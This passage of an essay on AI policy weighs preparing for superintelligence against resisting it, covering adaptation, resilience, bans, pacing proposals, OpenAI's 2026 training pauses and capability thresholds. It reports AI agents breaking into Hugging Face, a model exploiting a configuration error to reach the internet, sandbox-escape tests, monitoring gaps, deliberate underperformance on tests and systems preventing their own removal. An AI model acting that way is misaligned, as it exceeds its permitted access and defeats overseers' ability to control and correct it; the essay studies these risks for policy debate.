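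The argument needs only a much looser connection between the other abilities and the first. Chalmers calls it an open question how strongly they will correlate, and notes that a correlation among people may not hold among machines. The general factor in language models is some evidence for his argument, since models that do well at programming usually do well at maths and science too. But the benchmarks used to measure it don't include tasks such as negotiating a peace treaty or running a hospital, and it was found in models that people built.

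Chalmers also replies that a system that is bad at a task might still be able to build another system that is good at it. For example, AlphaGo Zero didn't need a champion player to teach it. This works best when the designer can tell whether the new system has succeeded. An AI system that does AI research but can't tell good political judgment from bad would have trouble building a system with good judgment, however quickly its programming skills improved.

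## Whether societies should prepare for superintelligence or resist it

People who expect superintelligence often conclude that societies should get ready for it instead of trying to stop it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Superhuman AI will come whatever people do.
2. Resisting it is therefore a waste of effort.
3. Preparing for it reduces the harm it will cause.
4. So societies should prepare for superhuman AI instead of resisting it.

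Altman's blog post "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) comes close to the first premise. He writes that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted in Zvi, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*). An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return. Altman wants developers to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He trusts society to adapt quickly, but he doesn't explain why nobody could still stop the takeoff. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reports a heated debate about his claim on social media.

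Competition makes superhuman AI hard to prevent, but not inevitable. The argument has other problems even if we grant the first premise.

### Delay and insurance

Even if societies can't prevent superintelligence, resisting it could still be useful, because a delay could give them more time to prepare. Similarly, engineers who can't save a failing dam may still be able to hold the water back for two days, which gives the residents below time to leave.

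Suppose that superhuman AI would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if it arrived today, and that each extra year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. A one-year delay then lowers the risk to 8 per cent, which saves an expected 160 million of the 8 billion people alive. But about 60 million people die every year, and AI might have saved some of them had it not been delayed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his own father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later.

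With these numbers, the delay is worthwhile even if AI would have prevented every death that year. If the initial risk is only 1 per cent, the same delay saves an expected 16 million people, so it leads to more deaths than it prevents if AI would have prevented more than about a quarter of the year's deaths. The delay also achieves nothing if researchers waste the year or a more reckless developer takes the lead. But delay can be very valuable even if superhuman AI is certain to arrive.

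Preparation can be worthwhile even if superhuman AI never comes. If preparing cost $20 billion and would prevent $400 billion of damage, it would be worth the money as long as the chance of needing it was above 5 per cent. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for starting now to build up governments' ability to oversee AI. It assumes only a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and it treats the form this AI might take as deeply uncertain.

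The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust calculations of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If reasonable people put the chance anywhere between 0.1 and 50 per cent, a break-even point of 5 per cent is little help in deciding what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast is right.

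The conclusion also wrongly assumes that a society has to choose between preparing for superintelligence and resisting it. In climate policy, governments cut emissions and build sea walls at the same time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws this comparison and cites an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

### What preparation consists of

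Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which abilities developers create and how they spread. Harm arises in five stages: developers build a system, other people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two stages and adaptation on the last three.

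Terrorists could use AI to attack a power grid. A society can avoid some attacks by detecting intruders early and making prosecution likely. It can defend against the rest with AI tools that find and repair weaknesses in the grid's software. If an attack succeeds, it can remedy the damage with backup power for hospitals and regular practice in restarting the grid.

The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply. If there are 100 attacks a year, 20 per cent succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected annual damage is $200 million. Halving the number of attacks, the success rate and the cost of each success reduces the damage to an eighth, or $25 million. But if better AI then makes attacks ten times as common, the damage rises to $250 million, more than at the start.

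Adaptation therefore has to be continuous. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society assesses risks, looks for possible responses, carries them out, and measures whether they work. The cycle can be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did.

Remedies also have limits, and none exists for human extinction. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies leave more and more important decisions to AI. They suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from power, much as competition authorities step in against companies. That could work against a badly designed hiring system, but it would fail against a system able to prevent its own removal, which is the case that most worries people who fear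 superintelligence.

Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to restrictions on AI, so their work doesn't support the argument that societies should prepare for superintelligence because it is inevitable. They also recommend that companies release new systems in stages, which slows their spread and gives everyone else more time to adapt.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a much faster change. They argue that AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. In their summary of the paper, they say that a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI systems don't improve themselves and computing power soon stops growing.

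Human institutions would not speed up by the same factor. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. If events had moved ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had about 31 hours to resolve it, with the same advisers and the same need for sleep.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges" that such a period would bring, including new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI instead of on the loyalty of soldiers and officials, a scramble for resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. They argue that we can't leave all of these problems to a superintelligence, even if it would be better at solving them, because some will arise before AI can help and some opportunities to act will close early. This seems right. For example, it is easier to agree on how to share the resources of space before anybody knows who will be able to take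 them.

The argument is about what would happen if AI replaced researchers, so someone who doubts that this will happen soon can still accept it. Its weakest point is its claim about speed, since experiments would still take time.

### Resilience without superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, nearly 40 years after the first central power station. They also think the usual concept of "superintelligence" is incoherent. They argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale.

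Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. In their view, the danger is that capable systems will gain power and people will then lose control of them. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence focus on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful, for example by giving each system only the access its task requires and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

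This replaces a vague question about intelligence with a practical one about who gives which AI systems access to what. It doesn't make the danger small, though, because an AI system could take control of a badly protected computer network without scoring above people on any measure of intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured by the way organisations adopt technology. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, people would shut it down long before trusting it with something important. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the website Hugging Face, causing harm before anybody had adopted them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This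 is good evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment and much less from its development. But people noticed and stopped the agents, which fits their view that ordinary security can cope.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their case more broadly, arguing that advanced AI will not spread slowly and that controlling AI systems is not enough if they have the wrong goals.

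Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation is resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. They sort the policies into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Technical experts in government, research on risks |
| Defences that help in any future | Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers |
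| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Openly released models, several competing regulators |

The first three groups should help no matter what AI becomes. The fourth could backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, hospitals can use it to find flaws in their own software, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Preparation and resistance therefore conflict on this question, though not on most others.

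Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that restricting powerful models delays the spread of their capabilities by a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. The main task would then be to strengthen defences during those months. They mention stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

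Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. A restriction needs one order to a few companies, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies. The US federal government is not good at this kind of work. They sensibly conclude that it should improve, but its weakness also makes it risky to rely on resilience alone.

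### The case for a ban

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right. A signatory writing in Asia Times stresses that the statement calls for a global ban, unlike the 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause.

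The Statement puts the burden of proof on developers, just as drug regulation requires companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. This principle seems even more appropriate for a technology that could harm people who never agreed to use it. It also appears to be popular. In an American poll quoted in the comments on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 per cent thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe, and 5 per cent supported the current fast, unregulated development.

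Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more drastic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that countries should jointly ban the development of superintelligence and monitor even fairly small collections of advanced chips. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can read the resulting goals from those numbers. Evolution similarly shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people then invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would probably also end up with goals its makers hadn't intended. It would then take the resources it needed, and people couldn't correct the mistake afterwards.

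The last step is the most persuasive. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone. The Hugging Face attack also shows that agents can pursue something their developer didn't want. But the step from "unintended goals" to "everyone dies" needs more support. A system could have somewhat wrong goals and still leave people alive, or its makers could catch the problem in weaker versions first. So the argument justifies great caution better than the certainty of the book's title. Caution might be enough to justify a ban, since even a 10 per cent risk of extinction is far more than anyone accepts from a power station.

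Narayanan and Kapoor raise serious objections to a ban. They expect that experts will never agree on the risks of AI, so a ban meant to last until there is broad scientific consensus could last forever. They also think that enforcement would become steadily more oppressive as training got cheaper. They see no equivalent in AI to the scarcity of enriched uranium, which nuclear treaties rely on. Supporters of a ban can reply that the largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to detect than a computer program. This is a good reply as long as dangerous systems need that many chips.

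### Buying time

Slowing down is a proposed middle course between a ban and an unrestricted race. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments had changed his mind. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable system might do.

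Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading AI company with the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He insisted that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime, and supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

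Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that he was already looking at what might come after superintelligence. The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* also quotes Hassabis supporting the call and reports that Musk backed it.

Governments were less willing to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". CBS News and the Associated Press reported later in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country wouldn't put on the brakes. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. That reaction is understandable, since Amodei combined the proposal with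 export restrictions meant to keep China behind.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the chance of AI causing a disaster depends on what developers and governments do, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

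Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of ability once AI systems are improving themselves. Six 14-day waiting periods add up to 84 days. Anthropic would need 26 of them to gain a year, and the real delay would be shorter because its staff and older models can keep working during each one. Amodei calls the rule a small first step and an experiment, but it falls far short of a delay of a year or two.

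Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China will last, so a slowdown has to include China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

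The disagreement is mainly about how much time alignment needs. A country with a year's lead could slow down alone if a year is enough, but not if alignment takes ten years, in which case Amodei's plan fails however well Anthropic behaves. Nobody knows how long it will take. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good practice can make the risks very small.

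### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August, it announced that it was pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

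The pauses refute the strongest version of the first premise, because they show that a leading company can stop development within days, even during an intense race. Altman's own company has shown that turning back is possible, so his claim about an event horizon is wrong if he meant that nobody could.

The second pause was also useful. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production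 safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

However, both pauses were short and voluntary, and each followed a specific failure that engineers could work on. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses. A year-long slowdown would require every leading developer to give up income over a harm that hasn't happened yet, and eleven days without training is weak evidence that they would agree to that.

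### What each policy has to measure

None of these policies requires an IQ score for AI, but most require some other measurement, and some measurements are much harder to make than others.

| Policy | What somebody has to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Attacks, damage and recovery times | Rare disasters leave few data |
| Waiting period for each new model | Whether a model advances the frontier | Developers can make fewer, larger jumps |
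| Speed limit on progress | How much better models get each year | Requires a scale with equal steps |
| Cap on computing power | Chips or calculations used in training | The same computing power buys more ability over time |
| Ban on superintelligence | Whether a planned system would outperform people at nearly everything | Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist |

Resilience is the easiest to measure. A hospital can record how long it takes to restore its computers after an attack without having to estimate the attacker's intelligence.

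A speed limit is much harder. The same series of models can show steady progress on one scale and accelerating progress on another, so a developer could choose whichever scale made its progress look slow. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it is measured in days and requires only a ranking of models.

The ban would be hard to apply in time. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". People could argue for years about whether a system that outperforms humans on 95 tasks out of 100 meets that description, and by the time they agreed, the system would already exist. A workable ban therefore has to use something measurable in advance, such as computing power. Any such limit would need constant revision. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost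 at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to match it for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a spending limit meant to block a given level of ability would have to drop to a hundredth of its original value within four years.

A government could instead set a threshold in IQ points and require a licence for any model that scores above, say, 140. In TrackingAI's spring 2026 ranking, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 when given the puzzles as pictures and 73 when given them in words, so it would have needed a licence based on the first score but not the second. A developer could also lower a model's score from 145 to below the threshold by training it to get two more puzzles wrong, without changing its ability to break into a power grid. A harmless program that could solve only matrix puzzles would need a licence if it solved enough of them.

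OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for specific dangerous abilities. In its 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model at the lower High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

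This threshold is better than an IQ score because it describes the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent. A model that can't solve matrix puzzles would still cross it by attacking well-protected systems. But OpenAI writes the rules and applies them to its own models, and words such as "many" leave the company some discretion. The threshold also covers only a danger that somebody has already thought of.

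A test can also fail to find a dangerous ability that a model has. Suppose a model can break into a type of system in 5 per cent of its attempts. A test with 20 attempts will miss this ability 36 per cent of the time, and one with 100 attempts less than 1 per cent of the time. A model might also do worse on purpose if it recognised the test. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and paused internal work on the model where that work didn't meet stricter controls.
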